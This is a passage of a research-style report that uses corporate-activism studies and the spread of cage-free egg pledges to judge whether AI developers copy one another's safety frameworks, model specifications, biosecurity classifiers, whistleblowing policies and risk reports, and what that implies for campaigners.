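Amer and Bonardi used yearly environmental scores, from 0 to 100, for companies in Britain's FTSE 350 share index between 2001 and 2011. They combined these with records of boycott calls, campaign launches and critical reports collected by a British consumer group. For each company, they checked whether its score rose in the three years after activists attacked another company in the same industry over an environmental issue. They controlled for attacks on the company itself, its size and profits, and how often it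 appeared in the press.

The response came two years after the attack, and only the middle third clearly improved. The ranges below for the top and bottom thirds are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Company's position in its industry | Change in score two years after an attack on a rival | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Top third | −0.05 | −3.8 to 3.7 |
| Middle third | 5.8 | 1.9 to 9.7 |
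| Bottom third | 1.0 | −3.4 to 5.4 |

An increase of 5.8 points is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. That is modest for any one company, but impressive given that activists had not targeted these companies.

This fits Amer and Bonardi's prediction that only companies in the middle respond. They expect laggards to hold back because the public would not find their first improvements credible. But the evidence is weaker for laggards than for leaders. The bottom group contained only 50 companies, and its confidence interval includes an improvement almost as large as the middle group's. The difference between those two groups could be due to chance, so this study does not prove that a developer like xAI would ignore a campaign against Anthropic.

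Across all the companies, having at least one rival under attack had an effect too small to distinguish from chance. But each additional rival under attack raised a company's score by about 1.7 points two years later, a result unlikely to be due to chance. The study controls for changes that affected every industry in a given year, but not for events in a single industry. An oil spill, for example, could have both provoked activists and led oil companies to improve before regulators forced them to.

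Amer and Bonardi did not find that the company under attack improved first and its rivals later, as would be expected if the rivals were copying a concession. Their results also suggest that attacks did not change the best performers, even though activists attacked them most often. Pressing a leader may therefore change its rivals without changing the leader, which is almost the reverse of how a leader-first campaign is supposed to work.

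Other research finds that companies respond to pressure on their rivals. Amer and Bonardi cite Reid and Toffel (2009) on shareholder activism, Sam and Innes (2008) on boycotts and Zhang and Luo (2013) on online campaigns. A company's response to activists also depends partly on how its peers respond, according to the Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship's *What drives firm response to stakeholders* (2014).

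A 2009 campaign against the clothing maker Russell Athletic provides evidence on whether concessions themselves spread. Russell had closed a factory in Honduras after efforts to unionise its 1,300 workers. To get it reopened, the American student group United Students Against Sweatshops pressed the universities that bought Russell's clothes to drop the company. Within a year, more than 75 major universities, many of which had never been targets, had pledged to cut ties unless Russell reopened the factory, and Russell conceded.

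In *For activists disruption gains attention but education changes minds*, Briscoe, Gupta and Anner (2016) studied why universities joined by analysing the campaign's tactics and interviewing activists and administrators, including administrators at universities the students had not targeted. The students began with protests and sit-ins, which persuaded a few of the targeted universities. These tactics had little effect elsewhere, because administrators who saw others give in thought that universities should not yield to intimidation. The students then brought workers from the closed factory to speak on a few campuses, which persuaded universities on the tour and many that were not on it.

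Administrators who read that another university acted on workers' testimony learn something about Russell that is just as relevant if their own university has had no protests, whereas reading that it gave in after a sit-in teaches them that sit-ins work on that university.

However, the speaking tour came after the protests, so it benefited from the attention they had attracted and from the universities that had already joined. In the threshold model, those early decisions alone could have led other universities to join. Briscoe and colleagues think that disruption can make later persuasion easier. The campaign is good evidence that protests alone did not spread the practice, but much weaker evidence that the tour would have worked without them.

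### Using the findings in an industry of nine developers

For a campaign planner, the most useful result is that public pressure on one company can improve others. A group that presses one AI developer should therefore record what the other eight do, even if its target refuses. With so few possible targets, each developer has more reason to fear being next. But they all know that safety groups are watching them, so the others learn less from a campaign against one. The British effect took two years to appear, and a developer may replace its models several times in that period. The effect is also an average over 86 companies, whereas the middle third of nine developers is three. If each of those three independently had an even chance of responding, there would be a one-in-eight chance that none did.

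The Russell campaign suggests that campaigners should give rivals a reason to adopt the practice regardless of who won the dispute. If a developer agrees to let outside experts test its models before release, campaigners could ask it to publish what the tests cost, how long they took and which problems they found. Publishing these details should help most with practices that are cheap to copy. A university that dropped Russell could buy its sweatshirts elsewhere without losing students to its neighbours, but a developer that delays a release may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

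Businesses that buy AI models are the closer parallel to those universities. They far outnumber the developers and usually have a choice of suppliers, so a cascade among them does not depend on the thresholds of eight or nine companies. Campaigners could use evidence of a model's failures to persuade a few large customers to demand better testing, then take the same evidence to customers that nobody has pressed. This approach would work less well against Meta, which gets most of its money from advertisers.

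Success rates from other industries are the least applicable to AI developers, because they depend on the mix of soft and hard companies that activists chose to target. Nine developers are also too few to produce reliable success rates. A developer's own record under pressure is a better guide, though companies can change. Amer and Bonardi cite work by McDonnell and others (2015) on companies that ignored activists at first and became responsive after repeated attacks. One refusal from xAI should therefore lower the estimate of p for the next campaign, but not to zero.

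## How cage-free egg pledges spread from company to company

In 2015 and 2016, most of America's largest food companies promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Animal charities had pressed them in a planned order and used each promise to help win the next. A leader-first campaign would try to do roughly the same with AI developers.

At the time, about 90% of American laying hens lived in battery cages, which are stacked wire cages that give each bird less than half a square foot of space. Cage-free hens live in barns with perches and nests, though most never go outdoors.

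In *Why Are US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?*, Bollard (2017) counts over 200 companies that pledged, including all of the top 25 grocers and 16 of the top 20 fast-food chains. Their pledges covered about 225 million hens, or 70% of the country's non-organic flock, up from less than 5%. Bollard ran the farm animal programme at Open Philanthropy, which gave four of the charities about $3 million for these campaigns, so he had an interest in calling them a success. But he also says the grants may not have been needed, because the charities had won the early pledges without them.

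### The order of the campaign

The charities had been asking for cage-free eggs for a decade, with modest results. Whole Foods pledged in 2005, but most other early pledges came from niche companies or covered only some of a company's eggs (Mendez and Peacock 2023, *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards*). In 2011 the Humane Society of the United States agreed with egg producers to seek a federal law that would require larger cages. Congress refused to pass it, and after the deal collapsed in 2014 the charities went back to pressing companies. Most big farm animal groups agreed, for the first time, to campaign on a single issue.

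The charities began with food-service companies, which run canteens for universities, hospitals and offices. Fast-food chains came next, then food manufacturers and finally grocers. Bollard says that working through one sector at a time built pressure on companies to follow their peers. They didn't keep strictly to this order, since Costco pledged well before the other big grocers.

| Date | Company | How the pledge came about |
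|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Sodexo (food service) | Talks with the Humane Society; extended an earlier, partial pledge |
| By April 2015 | Aramark and Compass (food service) | Talks with the Humane Society |
| September 2015 | McDonald's | Years of lobbying, and the company's own research on hen housing |
| Following months | Taco Bell, Wendy's and other fast-food chains | Talks and campaigns after the McDonald's pledge |
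| December 2015 | Costco | A public campaign, after its chief executive had refused |
| March 2016 | Safeway (grocer) | A public campaign that began in January |
| By August 2016 | Kroger, Walmart and the other major grocers | Further campaigns |

The charities usually tried persuasion first. Josh Balk, who negotiated for the Humane Society, often started with a polite email to the chief executive (Shanker, 2015, *How the Humane Society convinced nearly 100 food companies*). The charities also held sessions to help companies' food buyers work out how to switch. If a company refused, the charities tried to show it their plan for a public campaign before launching the campaign. Many companies pledged at that point, so the charities often didn't have to carry out the threat.

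Companies that held out faced petitions, protests outside their stores, advertisements around their headquarters and videos of hens at their suppliers. In the hardest cases, celebrities such as Ryan Gosling wrote to them. Those that agreed got public praise, including advertisements in the trade magazines that their competitors read.

Each pledge gave the company's competitors an example to match. It also gave egg producers a reason to build cage-free barns, which made it harder for the next company to claim it couldn't get the eggs. McDonald's alone used about two billion eggs a year, over 4% of American production (Strom, 2015, *McDonald's Plans a Shift to Eggs From Only Cage-Free Hens*). By the end of 2015, the Humane Society's Matthew Prescott said he knew of no American producer unwilling to meet the demand (KQED, 2015, *The Year In Eggs*). He used this as an argument against the supermarkets,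 which he called "the final frontier".

### Whether each pledge led to the next

The same charities were pressing all these companies, so each might have given in regardless of what the others did. Bollard (2016), in *Initial Grants to Support Corporate Cage-free Reforms*, describes a case that helps separate the two explanations. Burger King pledged to go cage-free in April 2012, when the charities were turning to a campaign about the crates that confine pregnant pigs. He says no other major food company made the same pledge in the next two years, and the rush of pledges began only after the charities returned to eggs in late 2014.

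Burger King may have had two partial imitators, far fewer than McDonald's had three years later. Sodexo promised to buy cage-free shell eggs in August 2012, and Aramark did the same in 2013. But both companies buy most of their eggs in liquid form. According to Charity Entrepreneurship, a group that researches ideas for new charities, shell eggs were only about 15% of Sodexo's total and 13% of Aramark's.

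It is hard to say why McDonald's had so much more influence than Burger King. McDonald's was larger, but three big food-service companies had also pledged before it did, and the charities were ready to press its competitors. In the threshold model, one company's pledge can fail to persuade any others, while a few more pledges start a cascade, so the earlier pledges might have mattered as much as McDonald's size.

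The grocers are the best evidence of matching. Costco was the only big supermarket company to pledge in 2015. The charity Mercy for Animals launched its campaign against Safeway in January 2016 and won in early March, and by the end of that month seven of the top ten food retailers had pledged. Some of them probably wanted to avoid being the next Safeway. However, Open Philanthropy's first grants had arrived at the start of the year and let the charities run more and bigger campaigns at once, so some of the acceleration must have come from the extra pressure.

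Mendez and Peacock's data on 44 countries also suggest that campaigns influence more companies than they target. Countries had about 4.5 more pledges for each additional public campaign. But the charities won many pledges through private talks, and they probably held more talks in the countries where they ran more campaigns, so the ratio can't show how many companies pledged because of a campaign against another company.

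The pledges probably influenced other companies, but mainly when campaigners were there to use them. If a group wins a concession from Anthropic and then moves on to another issue, the concession might have the same result as Burger King's pledge.

### Bird flu, state laws and shoppers

Bird flu is the most obvious alternative explanation for the pledges. Between December 2014 and June 2015, an outbreak killed about 12% of America's laying hens, and from May to December 2015 the benchmark egg price was 61% above the previous year's. Cage-free eggs became relatively cheaper, and producers could refit their empty barns without cages. Charity Entrepreneurship modelled the cage-free share of egg production using its earlier trend, prices, shoppers' willingness to pay and the outbreak. These factors explained all but 0.6 percentage points of the 2015 share.

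That model is about egg production, though, and the dates of the pledges don't fit the price explanation well. The three food-service companies had pledged by early April 2015, before the sharpest rise in prices. Most of the grocers pledged in 2016, when caged egg prices fell by about 65% and cage-free prices by only 13%, so going cage-free was becoming relatively more expensive. The bank economist Trevor Amen likewise says in Poultry Times' *Cage-free egg pledges yielding to market reality* that 229 companies pledged just as egg prices were collapsing. The outbreak probably made it easier for producers to supply McDonald's, but it can't explain why Safeway pledged after a two-month campaign.

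State laws are harder to rule out. California voters passed a measure in 2008 that required more space for hens, and from January 2015 it applied to all eggs sold in the state. It allowed larger cages, so it didn't force anyone to go cage-free, but it made producers rethink their barns. Charity Entrepreneurship notes that Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities, considers this law the main reason the McDonald's campaign succeeded. Voters approved full bans on selling caged eggs in Massachusetts in November 2016 and in California in November 2018, after most of the big American companies had pledged.

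These later laws probably explain much of the growth in the cage-free flock since. *Will Companies Make Good on Cage-Free Pledges?* (Bollard, 2019) estimates that bans in four states would require another 46 million cage-free hens, including young birds, by 2024. The flock has grown by about 82 million since that estimate, so these laws alone could account for around half of the increase. The charities also campaigned for many of the laws, and companies that had already promised to go cage-free had less reason to fight them.

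Changing tastes are a weak explanation for the timing. Cage-free eggs had less than 10% of the market in August 2016, according to *How eggs became a victory for the animal welfare movement* (Brulliard, 2016). In a survey of more than 2,000 people cited by Charity Entrepreneurship, half would pay no more than 30 cents extra for a dozen. Costco's customers are also unlikely to have changed their minds in the few months between its refusal and its pledge. Public opinion still mattered, because a video of caged hens can embarrass a company only if its customers care about the hens. Many people dislike cages but buy the cheapest eggs anyway, and the charities appealed to that dislike.

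### What the pledges did for hens

Mendez and Peacock, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tested whether pledges changed how farms keep hens. They followed 44 countries from 2006 to 2018, recording each year the share of hens that were cage-free, the total number of company pledges, whether a law banned cages, and how many birds had died of bird flu. Their model separates changes within a country from lasting differences between countries, so that long-standing concern for animals in some countries does not make pledges look more effective than they are. They also checked whether growth in cage-free farming was causing the pledges and found no sign of it.

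In the preferred model, each additional pledge raised a country's cage-free share by an estimated 0.035 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.06). At that rate, the 16 pledges Canada gained in 2017 would mean better housing for about 147,000 of its 26 million hens. In the simpler linear models, the effect is only 0.014 points and not statistically significant, which would lower the Canadian figure to about 59,000. The estimated effect of a cage ban depends even more on the choice of model. It is almost zero in the preferred model but a statistically significant increase of 5.2 points in the linear ones.

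The study has no data on egg prices in most countries, and it counts a pledge from a small restaurant chain the same as one from Walmart. It also ends seven years before many pledges were due. It is moderately good evidence that pledges helped hens, but it did not test whether one company's pledge caused another's. Charity Entrepreneurship estimates that campaigns were responsible for 2.1 to 10 percentage points of the US cage-free share, which was about 16% in 2018. The upper figure is everything its model could not explain, including the effect of California's law.

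By February 2026, companies had fulfilled 64% of the cage-free pledges worldwide that were due by the end of 2025, according to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*. Open Philanthropy's *Crunch time for cage-free* (2025) lists McDonald's and Costco among the companies that had gone cage-free, and Walmart, Kroger and Target among those that had backed away from their pledges. *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026) reports that Land O'Lakes and the baker Flowers Foods removed their pledges altogether. The US Department of Agriculture estimated the cage-free flock at 148.8 million hens at the start of July (USDA, 2026), and its *Chickens and Eggs* (2026) gives a total of 312 million hens laying eggs for eating. That makes the cage-free share about 48%, up from 6% in 2014 but well short of the 75% or so that American companies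 needed to keep all their pledges.

### Why the pledge was easy to match, and whether AI is similar

Cage-free campaigns made one yes-or-no demand, that hens not be kept in cages, so everyone could see what a company had promised. Charities have had much less success with the Better Chicken Commitment, which makes five demands about chickens raised for meat. Companies have fulfilled only 6% of the Better Chicken pledges due by the end of 2025. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because that campaign is newer and the slower-growing breeds it requires are expensive.

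Safety frameworks are more like the chicken commitment than the egg demand, since a company can have a framework that promises very little. AI campaigners could make their demands more like the egg demand by asking companies for something specific, such as giving a named outside group four weeks to test every major model before its release.

Most of the American companies promised to finish switching to cage-free eggs by 2025. Agreeing cost them little at first, and each could expect its competitors to pay for the change at about the same time. The distant date also made it easy to do nothing for years. If every buyer had waited until 2025, there would not have been enough cage-free eggs, because producers need several years to convert their barns.

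AI developers can share a deadline too, and under the Seoul commitments they had less than a year to publish their frameworks. But a ten-year deadline would be almost useless for models that developers replace every few months. AI campaigners have to ask for changes that burden developers now, so they should expect more refusals than the egg campaigners got.

The charities had dozens of similar grocers to press, so they could keep going when one refused. They could also practise on one sector before moving to the next. An American group could press only about five AI developers, which differ more from one another than supermarkets do. If Meta refuses, the group has no similar company to try next.

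Campaigners estimated that cage-free eggs cost an extra 12 to 15 cents a dozen to produce, though an industry-backed study put the increase at 36%. By the campaigners' estimate, McDonald's would pay an extra $20 million to $25 million a year for two billion eggs, which a company of its size could easily afford. The producers had to pay for the new barns, which cost $30 to $40 per hen.

Dropping caged eggs was riskier for grocers than for McDonald's, because shoppers could go to a nearby store that still sold the cheaper eggs. Someone buying breakfast at McDonald's doesn't choose between two kinds of egg. This may be why Walmart, Kroger and Target broke their promises while McDonald's kept its own. In 2025, Target charged at least $4.69 for a dozen cage-free eggs in Chicago, where it also sold caged ones for $2.99. In Michigan, where no store may sell caged eggs, Target's cage-free eggs cost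 $2.99.

An AI developer would lose few customers by publishing test results, just as McDonald's would lose few by switching to cage-free eggs. Delaying a model is more like a grocer removing cheap eggs from its shelves, because customers may go to a competitor. Campaigners may be able to get companies to promise both, but without a law that covers every developer, companies will probably break the promise to delay much more often.

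As more companies pledged, producers converted more barns, so the next company could be more confident of getting its eggs. McDonald's expected purchases on this scale to eventually lower the price. Outside safety testing could also become cheaper and easier to get, because testers with more clients can hire more staff and reuse their methods, but delays would not get cheaper in this way.

The big farm animal groups largely agreed with one another about eggs, so a company that pledged to go cage-free could expect to satisfy most of them, at least on that issue. AI safety groups, which want anything from better testing to a complete halt, would find it harder to offer that assurance. Even the animal charities made a further demand in 2016, launching the Better Chicken Commitment while they were still collecting cage-free pledges. Food companies therefore did face a hold-up problem, but the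 egg demand was cheap enough that they agreed anyway.

The charities almost never ran public campaigns against egg producers, whose names most people don't know. They pressed the producers' customers, and the producers changed to keep the business. AI developers are suppliers too, but unlike the egg producers, they are famous enough for a campaign to press directly. However, they would have to pay for most changes themselves. The nearest equivalent of McDonald's would be a bank or hospital chain that buys a lot of AI.

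The egg campaign suggests that such customers need not be a majority. McDonald's and the three food-service companies together bought only about 7% of American eggs, but their pledges were enough to get some large producers to start converting. Customers might achieve even more in AI, because a developer that tests a model more carefully to satisfy one bank has also tested it for everyone else who uses that model, whereas an egg producer can convert one barn for McDonald's and keep its cages for everyone else. Customers would have this influence only while they have another supplier they would be willing to use.

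## Testing whether safety practices have spread among AI developers

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and by December 2025 eleven other companies had one. Anthropic takes this as evidence that its example influences the industry. If Anthropic is right, a campaign that starts with the most reputation-sensitive developer has a good chance of reaching the others. But the egg companies also changed one after another, and the same charities were pressing all of them. We would need further checks, beyond the adoption dates, to tell whether AI developers influenced one another or responded to shared pressure.

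### Four tests for a cascade

A run of adoptions is good evidence of a cascade if it passes four tests:

- The followers adopted the practice after the leader did.
- There are signs that they were responding to the leader, such as a public comparison, borrowed wording or a quick attempt to outdo what the leader had published.
- No common cause, such as a law, a summit or the same campaigners visiting every company, explains the adoptions just as well.
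- The followers adopted the substance of the practice as well as its name.

The order in which companies adopted a practice is weak evidence that it spread from one to another. If nine companies adopted it for nine unrelated reasons, one of them would still be first, and the other eight would appear to have followed it. The spacing of the dates is more informative. Adoptions that cluster soon after the leader's suggest that other companies were matching the leader, whereas adoptions that cluster just before a deadline suggest that the deadline was the main cause.

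It is hard to rule out a common cause when two companies adopt the same practice, but failing to do so doesn't disprove that one matched the other. A company might publish a framework because it promised a government it would, and it might have made that promise partly because publishing a framework hadn't hurt a rival. The substance of a practice also matters, because copying only its title protects nobody and shows competitors how little they need to do to keep up.

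### When each developer published a safety framework

| Developer | First framework | Months after Anthropic | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – | METR had just introduced the idea |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | METR's advocacy; Britain's first AI summit |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | The Seoul summit, days later |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 | The deadline agreed at Seoul |
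| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 | 17 for the draft, 23 for the final version | The Seoul deadline, then new European obligations |
| Mistral, Z.ai | None by June 2026 | – | Both had promised one at Seoul |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | None by June 2026 | – | Neither signed at Seoul |

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, confirms that Anthropic was the first company to adopt a responsible scaling policy (RSP) and that 11 companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

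There is less evidence that the other developers were responding to Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) says that its policy encouraged them, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight. Three months is short enough for a large company that OpenAI may have started work on its framework before it saw Anthropic's. Under their frameworks, several developers now measure risk partly by what competitors have released, so they clearly watch one another, but this doesn't show who copied whom.

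METR is the most obvious common cause of the early adoptions, since even Anthropic took the idea from an outsider. If METR made the same case to several developers, they might have accepted it at different speeds without paying much attention to one another. The British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its first AI summit, in November 2023.

The Seoul summit better explains the later frameworks. Only three companies had a framework when the commitments appeared in May 2024, and the other nine published theirs afterwards. Meta published its framework after 17 months without one, in the month it was due, and xAI released its draft the same month. All twelve companies with a framework had signed the commitments. Of the other eight signatories, six had published nothing by late 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, while IBM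 and Samsung had published documents that METR does not count as frameworks.

This doesn't prove that signing caused anyone to publish, because companies willing to write a framework were probably also more willing to sign. The Seoul commitments included thresholds, safeguards and conditions for stopping, all of which the three existing frameworks already had in some form. Anthropic's example may therefore have influenced Meta through the governments that drafted the commitments. That isn't matching by the definition used here, but a campaigner might value it just as much.

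Legal requirements explain the adoption of safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024 poorly, but they explain recent changes better. xAI finished its framework in the same month that European obligations for developers of general-purpose models took effect. Future of Life Institute reviewers note that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

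OpenAI's framework is therefore the best candidate for a direct match to Anthropic's, though METR's advocacy could also explain it. The timing of Meta's and xAI's frameworks fits the promise both companies made at the Seoul summit much better than it fits Anthropic's example.

### How much of the substance spread

METR's review of the twelve frameworks suggests that the easier elements spread most widely. All twelve companies describe some form of accountability and say how they will update their framework. Only eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities when they test it.

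*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, compares the same twelve frameworks in much more detail, scoring them on 65 criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard, and loses marks for vague wording such as "may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%.

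The researchers also calculated a peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing practice among its peers on every criterion. For example, if one company scored 80% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 10% and 80%, each would average 45%, but either could reach 80% by copying the other's stronger practice. In the latest version of the study, the peer ceiling for the real frameworks is 51%.

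| Area | Median | Best single company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks them | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Treatment: the safeguards themselves | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysis: how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 28% |

The typical framework gets about a third of the marks it could get by copying competitors. If the companies had fully matched one another, the median would equal the ceiling. Every company would have scored zero before September 2023, so something has clearly raised the typical score, but it is still well below what competitors had already shown to be possible. There is also little sign that the gap is closing by itself. The researchers could compare two versions of a framework for only two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind,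 and both had weakened some of their commitments.

Some of the missing provisions would be easy to copy, since they are public and setting them up wouldn't delay any models. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees its framework, but nine of the twelve companies score zero for having anyone similar. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises its leadership, earns 90%, and the next-highest scorers get 25%. The Emirati company G42 gets 90% for its risk committee, while Meta gets 25% and the other ten get zero. If companies were copying the substance of each other's frameworks, they would probably have started with provisions like these.

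Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices exist but most companies haven't adopted them, while in risk analysis there may be no good practices to copy. OpenAI already scores as high as the ceiling for risk analysis, so it could gain almost nothing there by imitating its rivals. Campaigners can show a company an existing example of good governance and ask why it hasn't followed it. To improve risk analysis, they first need a company to invent something better, which is a stronger reason to begin with a capable and willing developer.

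That developer need not be Anthropic. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored best. G42, for example, commits to an annual external audit of whether it complies with its framework. But a company with less capable models can promise more, because it is less likely to have to act on the promise soon. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which may partly explain why G42 came third.

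The ceiling is probably a little too high because it uses the best of twelve marks on each criterion, so an overly generous mark can raise it. The study also assesses what companies have written rather than what they do, and it predates the new frameworks that Anthropic and Meta published in 2026. These limitations fall far short of explaining the gap of 33 percentage points.

### Four other practices

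Frameworks are an unusual safety practice because governments specifically asked for them. Four other practices show more broadly which developers follow which others.

| Practice | First | Next | Not yet, among the nine developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published behaviour specification | Anthropic, May 2023 | OpenAI, May 2024 | The other seven, though Meta has promised one |
| Stricter safeguards against biological misuse | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | The Chinese developers, at least for their open models |
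| Published whistleblowing policy | OpenAI, October 2024 | Anthropic, December 2025 (partial) | The other seven |
| Regular public Risk Reports | Anthropic, February 2026 | Meta, in part, by June 2026 | Apparently the other seven |

A behaviour specification describes how a developer wants its models to behave, including what they should refuse and whose instructions take priority. In May 2023 Anthropic published 58 short principles, which it called a constitution. OpenAI published its Model Spec a year later and had revised it five times by the end of 2025, when it was about 28,000 words long. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list with a much fuller constitution.

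This looks like the back-and-forth that a race to the top requires, though Anthropic had less to lose by publishing a new constitution because someone had already extracted a long document about Claude's character from one of its models, and the company had confirmed that it was genuine. Neither company simply copied the other, since OpenAI's document ranks instructions in a chain of command, while Anthropic's prefers good judgement to strict rules. Still, each may have wanted a document to show alongside its rival's.

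Meta has promised a specification covering honesty, refusals and whether its models accept being shut down, and says it will publish results on how well the models comply. As of June 2026, it had not published the specification. The European Union's code of practice requires developers to describe their models' intended behaviour to regulators, but Meta declined to sign it. Matching other developers is therefore a more plausible explanation for Meta's promise than it would be for a signatory's.

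Other developers appear to have responded most quickly on safeguards against biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that screen users' inputs and the model's outputs and block dangerous content. Anthropic says some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers, but doesn't name them. The clearest case is OpenAI, which released ChatGPT agent with extra safeguards in July 2025 after deciding to treat it as reaching the "High" level for biology under its own framework.

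The two-month gap may partly reflect that the two companies' models were becoming dangerous at about the same time. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had judged that a version of its deep research tool without safeguards was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Once a model reached that level, OpenAI's own framework would have required safeguards whatever Anthropic did. The Chinese developers would find this practice hard to match even if they wanted to, because anyone who downloads their open models can run them without the classifiers. xAI's framework scored 5% for safeguards of all kinds in Stelling and colleagues' study, the lowest of the twelve frameworks.

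OpenAI was the first leading AI developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, which explains how employees can report dangerous or illegal conduct and how the company will protect them if they do. Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), a German group that supports whistleblowers, pointed out that OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) came after revelations about the company's highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses. Nine months after OpenAI published the policy, no other leading developer had published one. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, then launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies with more than 35 signatories.

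Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that Anthropic still had no public whistleblowing policy that November, but had told the institute's researchers that it planned to share more soon. Anthropic published one in December, 14 months after OpenAI. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it partial because it covers only breaches of Anthropic's safety framework. AIWI also credits Anthropic with being the first to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That seems too generous, because California's SB 53 was about to require large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers. The law doesn't require developers to publish a policy, but a company that has just had to write one has less reason to keep it private.

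On 12 January 2026, less than four weeks after AIWI's article, OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy. This revision is the best sign in any of these cases that one developer was responding to another. The technology reporter Rocket Drew treated it as a competitive move in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, but it could also have been a response to the California law, which had just taken effect.

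However, the two companies have not copied each other's best provisions. The Future of Life Institute marked the nine developers' policies out of ten, giving Anthropic 5.7 and OpenAI 5.4. OpenAI promises to acknowledge an employee's report within seven days and to tell the employee within three months what it is doing about it. Anthropic promises neither, but it lets investigators and anonymous employees write to each other, and it protects employees who go to outside AI safety bodies. OpenAI scored zero on both of those provisions. Google hasn't published its policy, but it scored 5.6 based on its answers to the institute's survey. The institute publishes those answers, so campaigners and competitors can read Google's description of its rules, though not the rules themselves.

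Risk Reports are too new for a fair test of whether the practice has spread. Since February 2026, Anthropic's framework has required it to publish a report every three to six months on what its models can do, how they might cause harm, what safeguards it has and how much risk remains overall. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances. GovAI hoped that other developers would adopt the practice, but worried that they would use the changes Anthropic made at the same time as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

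By June, Meta had the closest match. Its new framework provides for preparedness reports on its models and regular assessments of the risks from models it uses internally. Meta says it will give the authorities summaries of those internal assessments "as appropriate". But California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state such summaries, so the law probably explains Meta's wording better than Anthropic's influence does. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI do not appear to have promised a comparable series of public reports. OpenAI took a year to follow Anthropic's constitution, so the absence of such promises after a few months is only weak evidence that the practice won't spread.

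### The dispute over Anthropic's example

Anthropic says it published its framework partly to start a race to the top. It hoped rivals would introduce similar policies, and that these would become industry standards or shape new laws. It now counts this part of the plan as a success, citing other companies' frameworks, their biological classifiers, and the laws in California, New York and the European Union that build on the same idea. It admits that its thresholds did not produce the agreement about AI's dangers that it had hoped would lead governments and competitors to act.

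Anthropic also says it put its stricter biological safeguards in place at a reasonable cost. This may be the most useful part of its example for campaigners, because a competitor that calls such safeguards unaffordable has to explain why Anthropic could afford them and still sell its models.

Critics reply that Meta published a framework 17 months after Anthropic did, which is slow for companies that replace their models every few months. They also say that the developers least interested in safety can ignore the competition to look responsible, so it does not raise the minimum standard. By the time a slow follower adopts the leader's original practice, the leader may also have changed its own; METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework.

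The scores are mixed evidence that safety practices have spread. If the four developers without a published framework count as zero, the nine in the Future of Life Institute's ranking average about 14%, up from zero before September 2023, but the lowest score is still zero. The average is the better guide if every developer adds to the danger, and the lowest score is better if one careless company could cause a disaster.

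The critics overstate their case in one respect. The four developers that score zero are Mistral and the three Chinese companies. Among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the lowest score has risen from zero to xAI's 16%. That is still low, and the Seoul summit probably did more to raise it than Anthropic did.

Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, objects to the voluntary approach as a whole. He told Axios that there might have been less of a race if the companies had pushed to turn their commitments into law (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026). In July, after four leading developers had retreated from their pledges to pause, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

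Others argue about what the voluntary approach displaced. In the discussion of Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post by an Anthropic employee who worked on the new framework, one critic estimates that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and funding moved to plans that tie safeguards to test results. The critic would have preferred to press governments to limit the training of large models directly. Another participant thinks this exaggerates the shift. Defenders of the frameworks reply that governments were even less willing to slow AI down immediately, and that they had always expected frameworks to work mainly by leading to regulation. If so, the frameworks' success should not be measured by how many rivals voluntarily copied Anthropic, though that number is still the right measure for a campaign that relies on matching.

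The most encouraging cases for such a campaign all involve Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete for many of the same customers and employees. A group that wins a concession from one can reasonably hope the other will respond, perhaps within months. Meta and xAI have mostly acted when a government had set a deadline, so a group that wants them to follow should try to get a government to set one.

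## Commitments that depend on what competitors do

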